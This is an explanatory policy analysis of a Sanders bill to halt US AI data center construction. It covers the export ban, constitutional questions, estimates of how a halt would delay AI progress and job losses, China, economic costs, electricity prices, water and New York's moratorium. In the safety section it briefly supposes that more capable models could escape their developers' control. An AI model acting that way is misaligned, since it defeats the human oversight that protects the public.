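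The report must include a certification that each data center has used no federal, state or local subsidies, which looks like a drafting mistake. Troutman counts 38 states that offer tax incentives for data centers, so if tax breaks are subsidies, many existing sites could not truthfully be certified. The bill doesn't specify what should happen to those sites.

To check compliance, the Energy Department could issue subpoenas, demand written answers, inspect sites and make future permits conditional on obeying the law. The bill contains no fines or other penalties for companies that keep building. Withholding future permits may not be a strong threat, because state and local governments handle most land use and construction permits for data centers, according to the Congressional Research Service. Federal lawyers could probably ask a court to stop the work, but if Congress wanted the halt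 to hold, it would do better to authorize such lawsuits in the bill.

### The export ban

The bill would require the Secretary of Commerce to ban sales of computing hardware for AI use to any country without laws "comparable" to the protections that would end the American halt. The ban would also cover resale between foreign countries and transfers within a country.

The bill's broad list of hardware includes semiconductors, computers, storage systems, networking equipment and anything else that contains an integrated circuit, while the sponsors' summary refers to "advanced AI chips and computing hardware." The ban is considerably narrower than the list because it depends on how the hardware will be used. An accountant in France could still buy an American laptop, but a French company could not buy an American network switch for an AI data center unless France had comparable laws.

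It isn't clear which countries would count as having comparable laws. The United States would not have the required laws itself when the ban began, so officials would have to compare foreign laws with ones it only intended to pass. A country might regulate AI products strictly and still have no rule about union labor on data centers. If "comparable" means matching every requirement, the ban would probably cut off close allies along with rivals. The bill also defines "AI data center" only for the section on construction, although the export section uses the same term.

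The sponsors see the bill's export ban as an answer to the objection about China. Sanders's office argued that the ban would stop a global race to be first to eliminate hundreds of millions of jobs, and Noor reported that China would be among the countries cut off. The bill's findings quote Amodei as favoring a slowdown if other countries slowed down too, and describe Hassabis as supporting a pause on similar terms. The American halt would begin without an agreement from other countries to do the same.

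The export ban could slow foreign companies that depend on American hardware, but it could not stop a country from building data centers with its own chips. Asterisk argues that long-lasting export controls push countries such as China to develop more efficient chips and independent supply chains. It also objects to the United States using its narrow lead to press its labor and environmental priorities on unwilling partners. Other countries might buy elsewhere, though some might pass safeguards to keep their access to American hardware.

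The moratorium bill's export ban restricts the movement of hardware but not remote access to it. A developer in a banned country could still try to rent compute in a country with comparable laws or in an existing American data center. According to the Congressional Research Service, AI developers in countries under existing US export controls reportedly rented remote access to advanced chips from cloud companies in third countries. Unlike the construction halt, the export ban has no clause that ends it.

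### Whether Congress has the power

No court has decided whether Congress may halt data center construction nationwide. In a September 2026 report summarized by Legis1, the Congressional Research Service found a plausible basis for such a halt in the Constitution's Commerce Clause, which lets Congress regulate trade between states. Lower courts have widely held that the internet is both a channel and an instrument of interstate commerce. Data centers are essential to the internet, so Congress could probably regulate how and where companies build them.

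Under another doctrine, Congress may not order state legislators or officials to act or refrain from acting. This may cause more trouble for the conditions than for the moratorium, which seems to avoid the problem because it applies directly to companies. A later law that ordered states to stop subsidizing data centers, or counties to hold votes on them, might violate the doctrine. Congress could instead forbid companies to accept subsidies or to build without local approval.

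The bill could also face lawsuits over property rights. WilmerHale lists several arguments that developers may use against moratoriums, most of them against state and local halts. Developers may claim that the government has taken private property, which the Constitution allows only with fair compensation, or has impaired existing contracts. A company forced to leave a building half-finished for an unknown length of time would have a more sympathetic claim than one with an empty lot. Even if it won, it might receive money instead of permission to build.

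Electricity rules could lead to separate disputes. Davidson (2026) reported in *Some lawmakers want to rein in data centers. It’s not that simple* that analysts considered the extent of federal authority over data centers untested. Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School expected states and the federal energy regulator to end up in court over who controls what. He was discussing energy legislation in general, but a law that guaranteed consumers no increase in their electricity bills would raise the same question of authority.

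### Supporters' and critics' readings

The AI Now Institute, which supports a federal moratorium, argues that local halts leave a collective action problem because developers who meet resistance in one place can move to a neighboring district with weaker rules. One project that met opposition in Memphis moved across the state line. A national halt would prevent such moves within the United States. This is a good argument for national rules, but it doesn't by itself show that they should begin with a halt.

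In *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Add Up*, Hodan Omaar (2026) of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, opposed the moratorium and argued that Congress could achieve each of the bill's aims more directly. It could require tests of AI models and more openness about them, change how utilities divide their costs among customers, and use data center investment to build up local industry. Omaar also found it inconsistent to call tech billionaires untrustworthy and then rely on their warnings. That is a fair criticism of the bill's findings, but people can reasonably take an executive's warning more seriously than the same executive's sales pitch.

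Other critics said that the bill would give China the lead in AI. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, said so in Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* (2026), and Daly (2026), in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, reported the same objection from Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat. The export ban at least partly answers this objection, since it would also restrict China's supply of hardware, but its effect depends on how much China still needs from American companies.

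Omaar's direct remedies overlap with the laws that the bill requires before construction can resume, so the disagreement is partly about order. Omaar would pass the remedies while construction continues, but the sponsors would stop construction first. Stopping first gives AI companies a strong reason to want Congress to act. WilmerHale makes a similar point about state and local pauses, which can give governments leverage while they write permanent standards.

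A county can write rules about noise and water in a few months, and New York's statewide halt lasts one year. Under Sanders's bill, Congress would have to agree on how to approve AI products, share the industry's wealth and prevent job displacement before anyone could finish a data center. Companies that wanted the halt to end would find it easier to ask Congress to repeal it and leave the other issues for later.

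## Whether halting construction would protect jobs

Because Sanders's bill would let existing data centers keep running, it could protect jobs only indirectly. The effect would have to pass through five steps:

1. Companies build fewer data centers.
2. AI developers and their customers have less compute than they would have had.
3. AI improves more slowly or costs more to use.
4. Employers adopt it more slowly.
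5. Machines displace fewer workers.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* reported in March 2026 that Sanders wanted to slow the technology and give Congress time to debate guardrails. Protecting jobs requires all five steps, rather than just the first three needed for that aim, and the effect could weaken at each step.

### From construction to compute

The first two steps are the strongest part of the argument. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Those chips need buildings, electricity and cooling. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If companies had to stop building, US capacity would stop growing once they had filled their empty racks, and the bill's ban on "upgrading"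 might prevent them from filling those.

Individual companies could keep expanding their compute for a time after a halt. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* points out that much of it lies outside the leading developers. If the total supply were frozen, a developer renting a tenth of it could still triple its compute by outbidding other users. Epoch AI expects that once the top labs hold a much larger share, their growth will depend more directly on total chip production, which could slow both the improvement of AI and its spread. A halt to construction would make the labs reach that limit sooner.

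### What the same sites could do after two years

AI progress comes not only from more compute but also from algorithmic efficiency, which means getting the same performance from fewer calculations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which beats GPT-4.5 on a range of tests although OpenAI probably used less compute to train it. The report estimates, based on a 2024 study, that efficiency improves two- to sixfold a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a figure of about threefold. At that rate, a developer could match today's model in two years with a ninth of the compute.

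Suppose Congress freezes US computing capacity for two years, and that capacity would otherwise have grown 2.6-fold a year, Epoch AI's recent figure for AI compute in general. Suppose also that efficiency improves equally fast with or without the freeze, and that the gains apply to running models as well as training them. "AI work" here means the number of tasks the data centers can do at today's quality, with the present amount set at 1.

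| Efficiency gain per year | AI work after two years, with halt | AI work after two years, no halt | Delay caused by the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35-fold | 1.8 | 12 | 18 months |
| 2-fold | 4 | 27 | 14 months |
| 3-fold | 9 | 61 | 11 months |
| 6-fold | 36 | 243 | 8 months |

In the threefold case, the frozen sites do nine times as much work as they do now. Without a halt, the country would have reached that level after about 13 months, so two years without construction delay AI by 11 months. If *c* is the yearly growth in compute, *e* the yearly gain in efficiency and *T* the length of the halt, then:

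delay = *T* × ln *c* / (ln *c* + ln *e*)

The halt therefore has a large effect on the amount of AI work but doesn't stop it from growing. If owners could also install newer chips, the delay would be shorter. Moore's law, the old rule of thumb for progress in chips, implies a doubling every two years, or a 32-fold gain in ten. After two years of such progress, the frozen sites would do 18 times as much work as now instead of nine.

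The slowest row comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which found that efficiency gains depend heavily on scale. An earlier estimate put the total gain over a decade at 22,000-fold, but for very small training runs the gain could be as low as 20-fold. Most of the measured progress came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

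This finding strengthens the case for a halt. If some improvements help only as training runs get bigger, freezing compute would also slow efficiency gains, and the delay would be longer than the threefold row shows. The finding also means a steady yearly rate is a simplification. A two-year halt might include no major discovery, or one as important as the transformer.

Automated research could have the opposite effect. *Mechanisms to Verify* warns that AI may do much of the work of finding better algorithms, because this is ordinary research and engineering. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, had recently been doubling about every month. Companies short of compute would have even more reason to look for ways to use less of it.

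### Training new models and running existing ones

A single U.S. site may already have enough computing power for the octillion-calculation training run that Sanders warned about. Epoch AI estimates that the Anthropic-Amazon data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, has computing power equal to about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 calculations a second. At 40 percent of its theoretical capacity, the site would finish an octillion calculations in about 41 days.

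A halt would have more effect on later models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, that amounts to 15-fold progress a year, which would fall to threefold if training compute stopped growing. At those rates, a two-year halt would set the leading developers back by about 14 months. The real delay would probably be shorter, because developers could move chips from serving customers to training.

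Job losses over the next few years may depend more on running existing models than on training new ones. Developers train a model once, but every use takes compute, so replacing millions of workers would take a lot of it. That could make a freeze effective, but the cost of running a model of a given quality falls quickly. Epoch AI found that it had fallen nine- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. An employer that first uses today's AI capabilities in 2028 would need much less compute than it would now.

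However, one of Epoch AI's findings suggests that a halt could cause a longer delay. Epoch estimates that capacity for running agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Agents are the kind of AI most likely to replace an office worker. If a halt kept out the chips behind this growth, the delay in the threefold case would rise from 11 months to 14.

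### From scarce compute to fewer lost jobs

When compute is scarce, its price should rise. Cy McNeill of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a moratorium "risks rationing access to digital services." McNeill meant this as an objection, but the argument that a moratorium would protect jobs depends on some rationing, because AI has to become expensive enough that employers keep people instead.

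In the earlier example of 100 freelance projects, the client pays $150 to try AI on each project and saves a $600 freelancer's fee on the 41.3 percent where it succeeds. Trying AI is worthwhile up to a price of about $248, so a shortage would have to raise the price by about 65 percent to bring the work back to freelancers. If the cost of running the model first fell ninefold, the slowest yearly decline that Epoch AI reports, the price would drop to about $17, and a shortage would have to raise it about 15-fold to have the same effect.

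Higher prices would also mainly drive out uses of AI that don't replace workers. A bank that can replace an analyst on $90,000 a year will pay far more for compute than a student who wants help with an essay. AI companies would probably cut back free chatbots and cheap entertainment before they turned away employers, which would leave the jobs most worth automating with the least protection.

A halt would probably do less to protect workers whom robots might replace, such as those in fast food and freight. The bill does not restrict robots, though companies train robot software in data centers.

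Even if the full effect of a halt carried through to jobs, it would only delay job losses. The staff's estimate averages 9.7 million displaced workers a year. If those losses came evenly and kept pace with AI work, an 11-month delay would mean about 9 million fewer displaced workers at the end of two years. If losses instead came at the rate company finance chiefs expected for 2026, about 502,000 a year, the same delay would mean about 470,000 fewer. Both figures are high estimates, because employers adopt AI for many reasons besides the supply of compute. The workers would still lose their jobs later unless Congress used the delay to help them.

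### Building abroad

The bill would halt construction only in the United States, and nothing in it keeps American employers from buying AI services from foreign data centers. An accountant in Ohio could still lose work to AI that runs in Norway. If companies built half of the canceled capacity abroad and American customers used it as easily as capacity at home, the delay in the threefold case would shrink from 11 months to about three.

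The bill's export ban is supposed to prevent this. It would cut off AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, making a US halt much closer to a worldwide one, at least at first. Sanders did not mention the export ban in his speech, though it matters to the argument about jobs.

It is less clear how well the export ban would work. Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips that American companies design, and a chip can go from there to a data center in the Persian Gulf without passing through the United States. Existing American export controls cover some foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. The bill uses the 2018 export law's definitions of exporting and reexporting but does not specify how the ban applies to foreign-made chips. If the ban covered only hardware shipped from the United States, companies could avoid much of it.

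### The race with China

White House advisers want to press on partly to stay ahead of China, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Their concern has some basis. On Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities, the best model with freely downloadable weights, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six or seven months behind the best closed models in October 2026. A two-year halt that set American developers back by 11 to 14 months could erase a lead of that size. Employers in the United States could also download a model like GLM-5.3 and run it in an existing data center, so American workers might lose their jobs to Chinese AI instead of American AI.

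However, China has much less computing power than the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that Huawei could increase its AI chip production a hundredfold by 2027 and still not reach half of Nvidia's output. High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, is a major bottleneck. Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

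Software is another obstacle. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and prone to bugs. It predicts that for at least the next few years, Chinese developers will prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them. They can still train on weaker Chinese chips at a higher cost, so a ban would slow them but not stop them.

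China's access to American hardware may therefore matter more than the number of American data centers. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The moratorium bill would forbid such sales for AI use unless China passed comparable laws. Halting construction would hold back both countries for a while if the export ban worked, but would benefit China if it didn't.

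A long halt would be riskier than a short one, and the bill has no end date. If the United States had ten times China's computing capacity (an invented ratio) and China's grew 2.6-fold a year while America's stood still, China would catch up in about two years and five months. Chinese factories probably can't supply growth that fast now, but Epoch AI expects Huawei's memory shortage to ease by 2028.

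Sanders replied in the Congressional Record that this is a race nobody should win, but that does little for a worker who could lose a job to AI whichever country builds it. His brief appeal for countries to work together is a better answer, but an agreement to slow down would need constant revision. As *Mechanisms to Verify* explains, better chips and algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less hardware each year, so inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller amounts of compute.

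### What a halt would cost the economy

Sanders puts four companies' spending on data centers in 2026 at $670 billion, which is plausible given that Epoch AI estimates total AI investment at close to $1 trillion a year. The New Carlisle data center cost about $35 billion, so $670 billion would pay for about 19 sites like it. But the four companies also build in other countries, and an American halt would not stop that spending.

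Sanders's comparison with the Moon landing is accurate only for an average year of the Apollo program. US gross domestic product (GDP) is about $32 trillion, so $670 billion is 2.1 percent of it. Apollo cost roughly $26 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about 0.2 percent of GDP in a typical year, which is consistent with Sanders's factor of ten. In 1966, near its peak, Apollo cost nearly 0.4 percent of GDP, which lowers the factor to about six.

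Stopping this spending would reduce GDP by less than the full 2.1 percent, because GDP counts only domestic production and much of a data center's cost is imported equipment. If half of the $670 billion went to imports and foreign sites, the direct loss would be about 1 percent of GDP. Falling share prices and canceled orders for power equipment could increase the loss. Even without a halt, data center spending adds to economic growth only while it keeps rising. Another $670 billion next year would support just as many jobs but add nothing to growth.

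On the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, the interviewer asked Sanders if he was aware that stopping all AI data centers tomorrow would put the US economy into "an immediate recession." *Bernie Sanders Says He Wants to Stop AI Data Centers* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that he answered that "maybe they should have thought about that" before putting so much money into a technology whose own leaders say it could be very dangerous. Sanders said he was "more than aware" that AI significantly affects the economy, and added, "Reap what you sow."

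In the words quoted, Sanders neither predicted a recession nor denied that his proposal could cause one. But Bolt (2026), in *Sanders Admits AI Data Center Ban Could Cause a Recession*, treated his answer as an admission, and Tangermann wrote that Sanders thought a recession looked inevitable. The question was also broader than the bill, because "stop all AI data centers" could mean switching off existing ones.

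Still, it was a poor answer for a senator whose main concern is workers. Investors may have brought their losses on themselves, but many people who lose their jobs in a recession, such as cashiers and carpenters, never invested in AI. Electricians and other builders on data center sites would lose work first. Some could move to building housing or power lines, though not all at once or in the same towns. The bill's promise of union jobs would help only those who worked on data centers after the halt ended.

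Whether saving jobs justifies risking a recession depends heavily on which forecast of AI job losses is right. The US labor force is about 170 million people, so a recession that raised unemployment by two percentage points would put about 3.4 million out of work. If the staff's forecast is right, a two-year halt could keep as many as 9 million people in their jobs for longer, which might justify the risk. If the finance chiefs are right, the halt would protect at most about 470,000 jobs, and the recession would eliminate about seven times as many.

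A recession might come even without a halt. Tangermann reported that Gary Gensler, a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, told CNN that heavy investment in a new technology eventually levels off and then "retrenches." If he is right, a halt could bring the slump forward, perhaps before companies had borrowed even more, but Congress would then be responsible for its timing.

### Time for safety rules

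In March, Sanders's office described the bill as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" for the safety of humanity. This safety argument would hold even if AI displaced no workers. If more capable models could help someone build a weapon or escape their developers' control, governments need time to write rules and test the models before they arrive.

A construction halt is better suited to slowing the development of dangerous AI than to protecting jobs. The safety argument doesn't depend on what employers do, and the most advanced training runs need the most compute. Delaying the leading developers by 14 months could help a lot if inspectors and safety researchers used the time well. But the New Carlisle calculation shows that developers could still do a training run of an octillion operations in an existing data center during the halt, and that run could produce a dangerous model.

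The time would also help little if Congress did nothing with it. Sanders told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Congress "has done virtually nothing to control AI and robotics." This inaction is a good reason to want a pause, but it also casts doubt on whether lawmakers would use one. When the halt ended, companies might have better algorithms and many new chips ready to install, so AI could improve rapidly just as the new rules took effect.

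Sanders has since proposed a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, which is a more direct way to deal with the most dangerous systems. Fortune's *Bernie Sanders* page carried a report on the bill on September 23, 2026. Such a ban would be hard to define and enforce, but it would target AI systems rather than the sites where they are developed, so a hospital or film studio could still finish its data center.

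### The staff report's own remedies

The Senate HELP Committee minority staff had proposed ways to help workers without limiting construction. Their measures would act at different points in a worker's life:

| Measure | Before a layoff | After a layoff | Who might get little help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt on construction | May postpone it | No direct help | Workers whom today's AI can replace |
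| 32-hour week with no loss in pay | Spreads the remaining work among more people | More openings, if employers hire | Workers whose whole occupation disappears |
| Robot tax | Makes replacing people more expensive | Money for support | Workers at companies that the tax doesn't cover |
| Worker ownership and board seats | A share of profits and a say in how the company uses AI | Severance pay in company stock | Workers at small companies |
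| Better unemployment insurance | No direct help | Income while looking for work | People who never found a first job |

A shorter week can save many jobs if automation is moderate. If 100 people work 40 hours a week and AI takes over a fifth of those 4,000 hours, the remaining 3,200 are exactly enough for all 100 to work 32 hours. If AI takes over 58 percent, the share of jobs in the staff's forecast, the remaining 1,680 hours are enough for 42 people working 40 hours or about 52 working 32. Keeping weekly pay the same also raises the cost of an hour's work by 25 percent, which gives employers another reason to automate.

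A robot tax acts directly on the decision to replace someone. In the freelance example, a tax of about $98 on each attempt would eliminate the client's savings from AI. If employers had to pay the tax wherever the AI ran, they could not avoid it by using a data center abroad, and the government would have money for the people displaced. It is hard to decide what to tax, because a spreadsheet also replaces clerks, and a tax on everything that saves labor would make the country poorer. The staff proposed an excise tax on AI and automation but did not set a rate or say how the government should measure a machine's use.

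They also wanted to end tax breaks that let companies write off investments quickly, and cited an estimate that this would raise about $1.5 trillion over ten years. Divided among the forecast 97 million displaced workers, that is about $15,500 each, which is less than half a year's pay for many of them and nowhere near enough. If the forecast is far too high and only 10 million workers are displaced, it would be $150,000 each, which could make a real difference.

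Under the ownership plan, large companies would have to give workers at least 20 percent of their stock over ten years and let them choose at least 45 percent of the board. With a minority of the seats, workers could argue against layoffs but could not block them alone. The staff's proposal for severance in stock would give people laid off because of AI a share in the profits from replacing them. That stock could be worth a great deal or almost nothing, depending on how the company does, and a laid-off worker with rent to pay may prefer cash.

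Unemployment insurance is the simplest remedy and probably the most useful in the first months after a layoff. It would work no matter who built the AI or where it ran. The staff called for expanding and modernizing it but did not specify a benefit level or duration, so its cost is hard to compare with that of a halt. They also suggested requiring companies to report when automation causes layoffs. This would not support workers financially, but it would provide some of the evidence that the forecast lacks.

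The staff pointed to dockworkers on the East, Gulf and West Coasts, who have negotiated contract protections against losing their jobs to automation. Such agreements affect the employer's decision directly and don't require a limit on compute. But the staff also noted that only 9 percent of American workers belonged to a union in 2024, so most have no union contract that could include these protections.

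Young people looking for a first job are the hardest to help with any of these measures. They have no employer to give them stock, and unemployment insurance usually requires a work history. A shorter week might open some jobs to them, and a halt might give them another year before AI improves. In June 2026, Sanders proposed a public stake in the country's largest AI companies, which NPR covered in *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*. If that stake paid a dividend to everyone, it would reach people who have never been hired.

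## What has happened where data centers were built or halted

Sanders also wants a halt so lawmakers can keep AI from raising electricity costs or harming the environment. These concerns are easier to check than his job forecast, because many places have had large data centers for years and a few have stopped approving new ones.

### How a data center changes other people's bills

Part of every electricity bill pays for poles, wires and substations, which cost about the same however much power flows through them. A big new customer can therefore lower everyone else's share. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on its grid and sells a billion kilowatt-hours (kWh), so that each kWh carries 10 cents of grid costs. A data center then buys another 250 million kWh a year at the same rate as everyone else. What happens to the other customers depends on how much new equipment the utility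 needs to serve it:

| Extra grid costs per year | Total grid costs | Grid cost per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | 8.0 cents |
| $10 million | $110 million | 8.8 cents |
| $25 million | $125 million | 10.0 cents |
| $40 million | $140 million | 11.2 cents |

Bills also cover the electricity itself, and a large new customer usually raises its price, at least until someone builds more power plants. In most wholesale markets, the most expensive plant that has to run sets the price for all of them. If plants charging 4 cents per kWh used to meet demand and a data center means the grid also needs one that charges 6 cents, other buyers on that market pay 6 cents too.

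A data center may also never open, or may close early, after the utility has built lines and plants for it. Regulators call such equipment "stranded assets," and the remaining customers may have to pay for it.

The same data center could therefore cut bills on a grid with plenty of spare capacity and raise them on a crowded one. Wiser (2025) wrote that the effect "could go either way" in *Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices*, a set of slides from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

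### Evidence that data centers lowered rates

*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026), a study by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), estimates that data centers modestly lowered average US retail electricity rates between 2015 and 2024. EPRI gets much of its funding from utilities, which earn more by selling to data centers. Comparing states can be misleading because developers look for cheap power, so data centers may seem to lower prices when they have only moved to where electricity was already cheap. To address this, the researchers used instrumental variables, a technique that isolates the part of data center growth that comes from something other than electricity prices.

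*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* found that a 10 percent increase in data center capacity lowered residential electricity prices by about 0.4 percent. The average household lived in a state where capacity grew by 160 percent between 2019 and 2024, which the paper estimates lowered rates by 6 percent. If the effect compounds with each 10 percent of growth, the fall is closer to 4 percent. Both figures are averages and could hide increases in particular towns. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a review by the consultancy E3, cites a Georgia Tech working paper that found a small average increase in rates in a subset of US counties after their first data center arrived.

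Households have still seen their bills rise. Utility Dive (2026) reported that residential rates had risen 33 percent since 2019, but most of that was general inflation. After adjusting for inflation, average rates for all customers were 3 percent higher than in 2019. They rose 2.6 percent in 2025, so nearly all of the real increase came in the year after EPRI's data end. Natural gas also cost more that year, so data centers can't explain all of the increase.

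Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group's *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026) also found that growing demand in a state had historically gone with falling prices, whether or not the state had many data centers. The researchers warned that this might not continue, and gave the region run by the grid operator PJM as an example.

### The price jump in the PJM region

PJM manages the grid in all or part of 13 states, including Virginia, where data centers use more than a fifth of the electricity. It holds auctions that pay power plants to be available in a later year. These "capacity" payments come on top of the price of the electricity, and utilities pass them on to customers. State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) gives the results of the last five main auctions:

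| Year of supply | Price per megawatt per day |
|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 |

New Jersey's investigators blame rising demand and weak investment in new power plants. Investors hesitate to build because they don't know how many data centers will actually be built or how PJM will change its market. Temporary caps kept the last three prices from going higher.

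For a household that uses 2.5 kilowatts when the whole grid is at its busiest, the share of capacity costs would be about $2 a month at the 2024/25 price and about $25 at the 2028/29 price. The $25 is the most the household would pay at that level of use, because many utilities own their power plants or have separate contracts, which protects them from the auction price (PJM, 2026). For the same reason, the $16.4 billion total of the July 2026 auction overstates what customers will pay.

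Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, told Utility Dive that data centers accounted for $29.4 billion, or 46 percent, of the $63.6 billion in capacity charges from the last four auctions. At that share, data centers would be responsible for about $11 of the household's $25.

PJM has to buy power plants' capacity in advance, so customers pay for forecast demand. In the December 2025 auction, the monitor linked $6.5 billion in charges to data centers, and about $6.2 billion of that to ones that companies had not yet built but might open in time to use the capacity, Utility Dive reported. If some are never built, households will still have paid for the capacity meant for those data centers.

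A halt to construction might therefore lower future capacity prices in this region fairly quickly, because PJM could cut its demand forecasts before the next auction. But the first cuts might not lower bills. PJM's latest auction hit the price cap and still bought less capacity than its reliability standard calls for, so lower demand would reduce the shortage before it reduced the price.

### A forecast for Texas

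Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modeled what would happen if developers built all 371 data centers announced in Texas by 2030. These would need 38.9 gigawatts (GW), or 38,900 MW. The researchers combined models of power plants, the wholesale market and transmission lines with the rules for dividing costs among customers. For a household that uses 1,000 kWh a month, their results work out as follows:

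| Scenario | Added cost per kWh | Added cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Representative case | 1.64 cents | $16.40 |
| New gas plants near the data centers | 0.92 cents | $9.20 |
| Data centers don't share transmission costs | 1.87 cents | $18.70 |

In the representative case, 68 percent of the increase came from higher wholesale prices and the rest from transmission charges. A rule that made a data center pay for every new power line would therefore leave about two-thirds of the increase in place. Many proposals, including the condition about utility bills in Sanders's bill, bring to mind a data center that doesn't pay for its own lines. Letting developers build power plants nearby did more to limit the increase, although burning gas causes pollution.

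Developers often announce more projects than they build, and some propose the same project in several places, so 38.9 GW is probably too high. But Zhou and colleagues' result is more relevant to the next few years than a study of 2015 to 2024. Data centers used about 4.5 percent of US electricity in 2024, and EPRI projects 9 to 17 percent by 2030. Even if a grid had enough spare capacity for the 2024 demand, it may need a lot of new construction to meet the 2030 demand.

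### Water

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that US data centers directly used about 17 billion gallons of water in 2023, mostly for cooling. That is about what 155,000 families use at 300 gallons a day each, a small share of the country's more than 130 million households. The power plants that supply the data centers used about 12 times as much water as the centers did directly.

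Local figures for water use are more useful than national totals, because a town can't easily bring in water from a wetter state. In The Dalles, Oregon, Google's data centers used 355 million gallons of water in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's total use. In Virginia, the legislature's auditors reported in 2024 that most data centers used no more water than a large office building, although a few used far more.

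Much of the difference comes from the cooling system. Evaporating water removes heat using little electricity. A sealed system that recirculates the same liquid needs much less water but usually more electricity, so a rule that protects a town's wells can add to the load on the grid. That is a good trade in a dry place with plenty of power, but it may not be in northern Virginia.

### Local jobs

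Building a data center takes far more workers than running one. Virginia's auditors found that a typical large building had up to 1,500 workers on site at the peak of construction and about 50 full-time workers afterwards, roughly half of them contractors. They estimated that the industry supported about 74,000 jobs in the state, mostly because developers kept building. Building unions are among the strongest opponents of a halt because construction jobs depend on a steady supply of new projects.

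Developers' promises show the same pattern:

| Project | Announced cost | Construction jobs | Permanent jobs | Cost per permanent job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former paper mill in Jay, Maine | $550 million | More than 800 | At least 100 | Up to $5.5 million |
| Meta in Louisiana, first announcement | $10 billion | 5,000 at the peak | 500 | $20 million |

The high cost per job looks worse when taxpayers contribute, though it isn't a problem if a company spends its own money. Stream US Data Centers wants $1.43 billion in sales tax exemptions for a proposed $19 billion site in the town of Alabama, New York, according to Orleans Hub's *NY puts one-year moratorium on large-scale data centers* (2026). Even if the site created 1,000 permanent jobs, the exemptions would cost $1.43 million per job.

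Local governments often care more about property tax than about jobs. A data center adds expensive equipment to the tax roll and few children to the schools. For a small town, this can be the best argument for approving one, regardless of how many people it employs.

### Sanders's Louisiana example

Sanders told the Senate that Meta's data center in Louisiana would be the size of Manhattan and use as much electricity as 1.2 million homes. He overstated its size. The site Meta announced in Richland Parish, in the rural northeast of the state, covers 2,250 acres, about 15 percent of Manhattan's roughly 14,500. Even if Meta doubled the site, it would be less than a third the size of Manhattan. Mark Zuckerberg had made the weaker claim that the project would cover a significant part of Manhattan's footprint.

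The comparison with 1.2 million homes is reasonable and may turn out to be low. At the Congressional Research Service's rate of 80,000 households per 100 MW, that many homes use as much electricity as a site drawing 1,500 MW around the clock. Meta planned to reach about 2,000 MW by 2030, equal to 1.6 million homes, and eventually up to 5,000 MW, equal to 4 million homes, or more than twice the roughly 1.8 million households in Louisiana.

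The project also illustrates the risk of stranded assets. In August 2025, the utility Entergy won approval to build three gas plants for it, totaling about 2,260 MW. Meta's contract runs for 15 years, but gas plants can operate for 30 or more. If Meta leaves when the contract ends, Entergy will need other buyers for the power, or its other customers could have to pay for plants they don't need.

### New York's moratorium

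Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on July 14, 2026, creating the country's first statewide moratorium on large data centers. ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026) reported that the state wanted time to write rules that protect the environment and the grid. By May 2026, developers had asked to connect nearly 12 GW of data centers to New York's grid, including more than 8 GW requested in 2025.

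The order is much narrower than that headline. According to the law firm DLA Piper's note *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), it requires the state's Department of Environmental Conservation to stop processing certain permits for new or expanded data centers of 50 MW or more. Developers can go on building if they need no permit from the department or if it had already judged their application complete. Local permits are unaffected, and sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care are exempt. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) stresses that the order is not a blanket ban.

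Hochul's office said the pause would last "up to one year," but its end is tied to a statewide study of data centers' environmental effects, according to Hodgson Russ' *New York State Issues Data Center Community Investment Framework Policy Outline*. The pause will end early if the Department of Public Service publishes the final study in less than a year. If the study is late, the state will have to choose between keeping the governor's deadline and waiting for the study.

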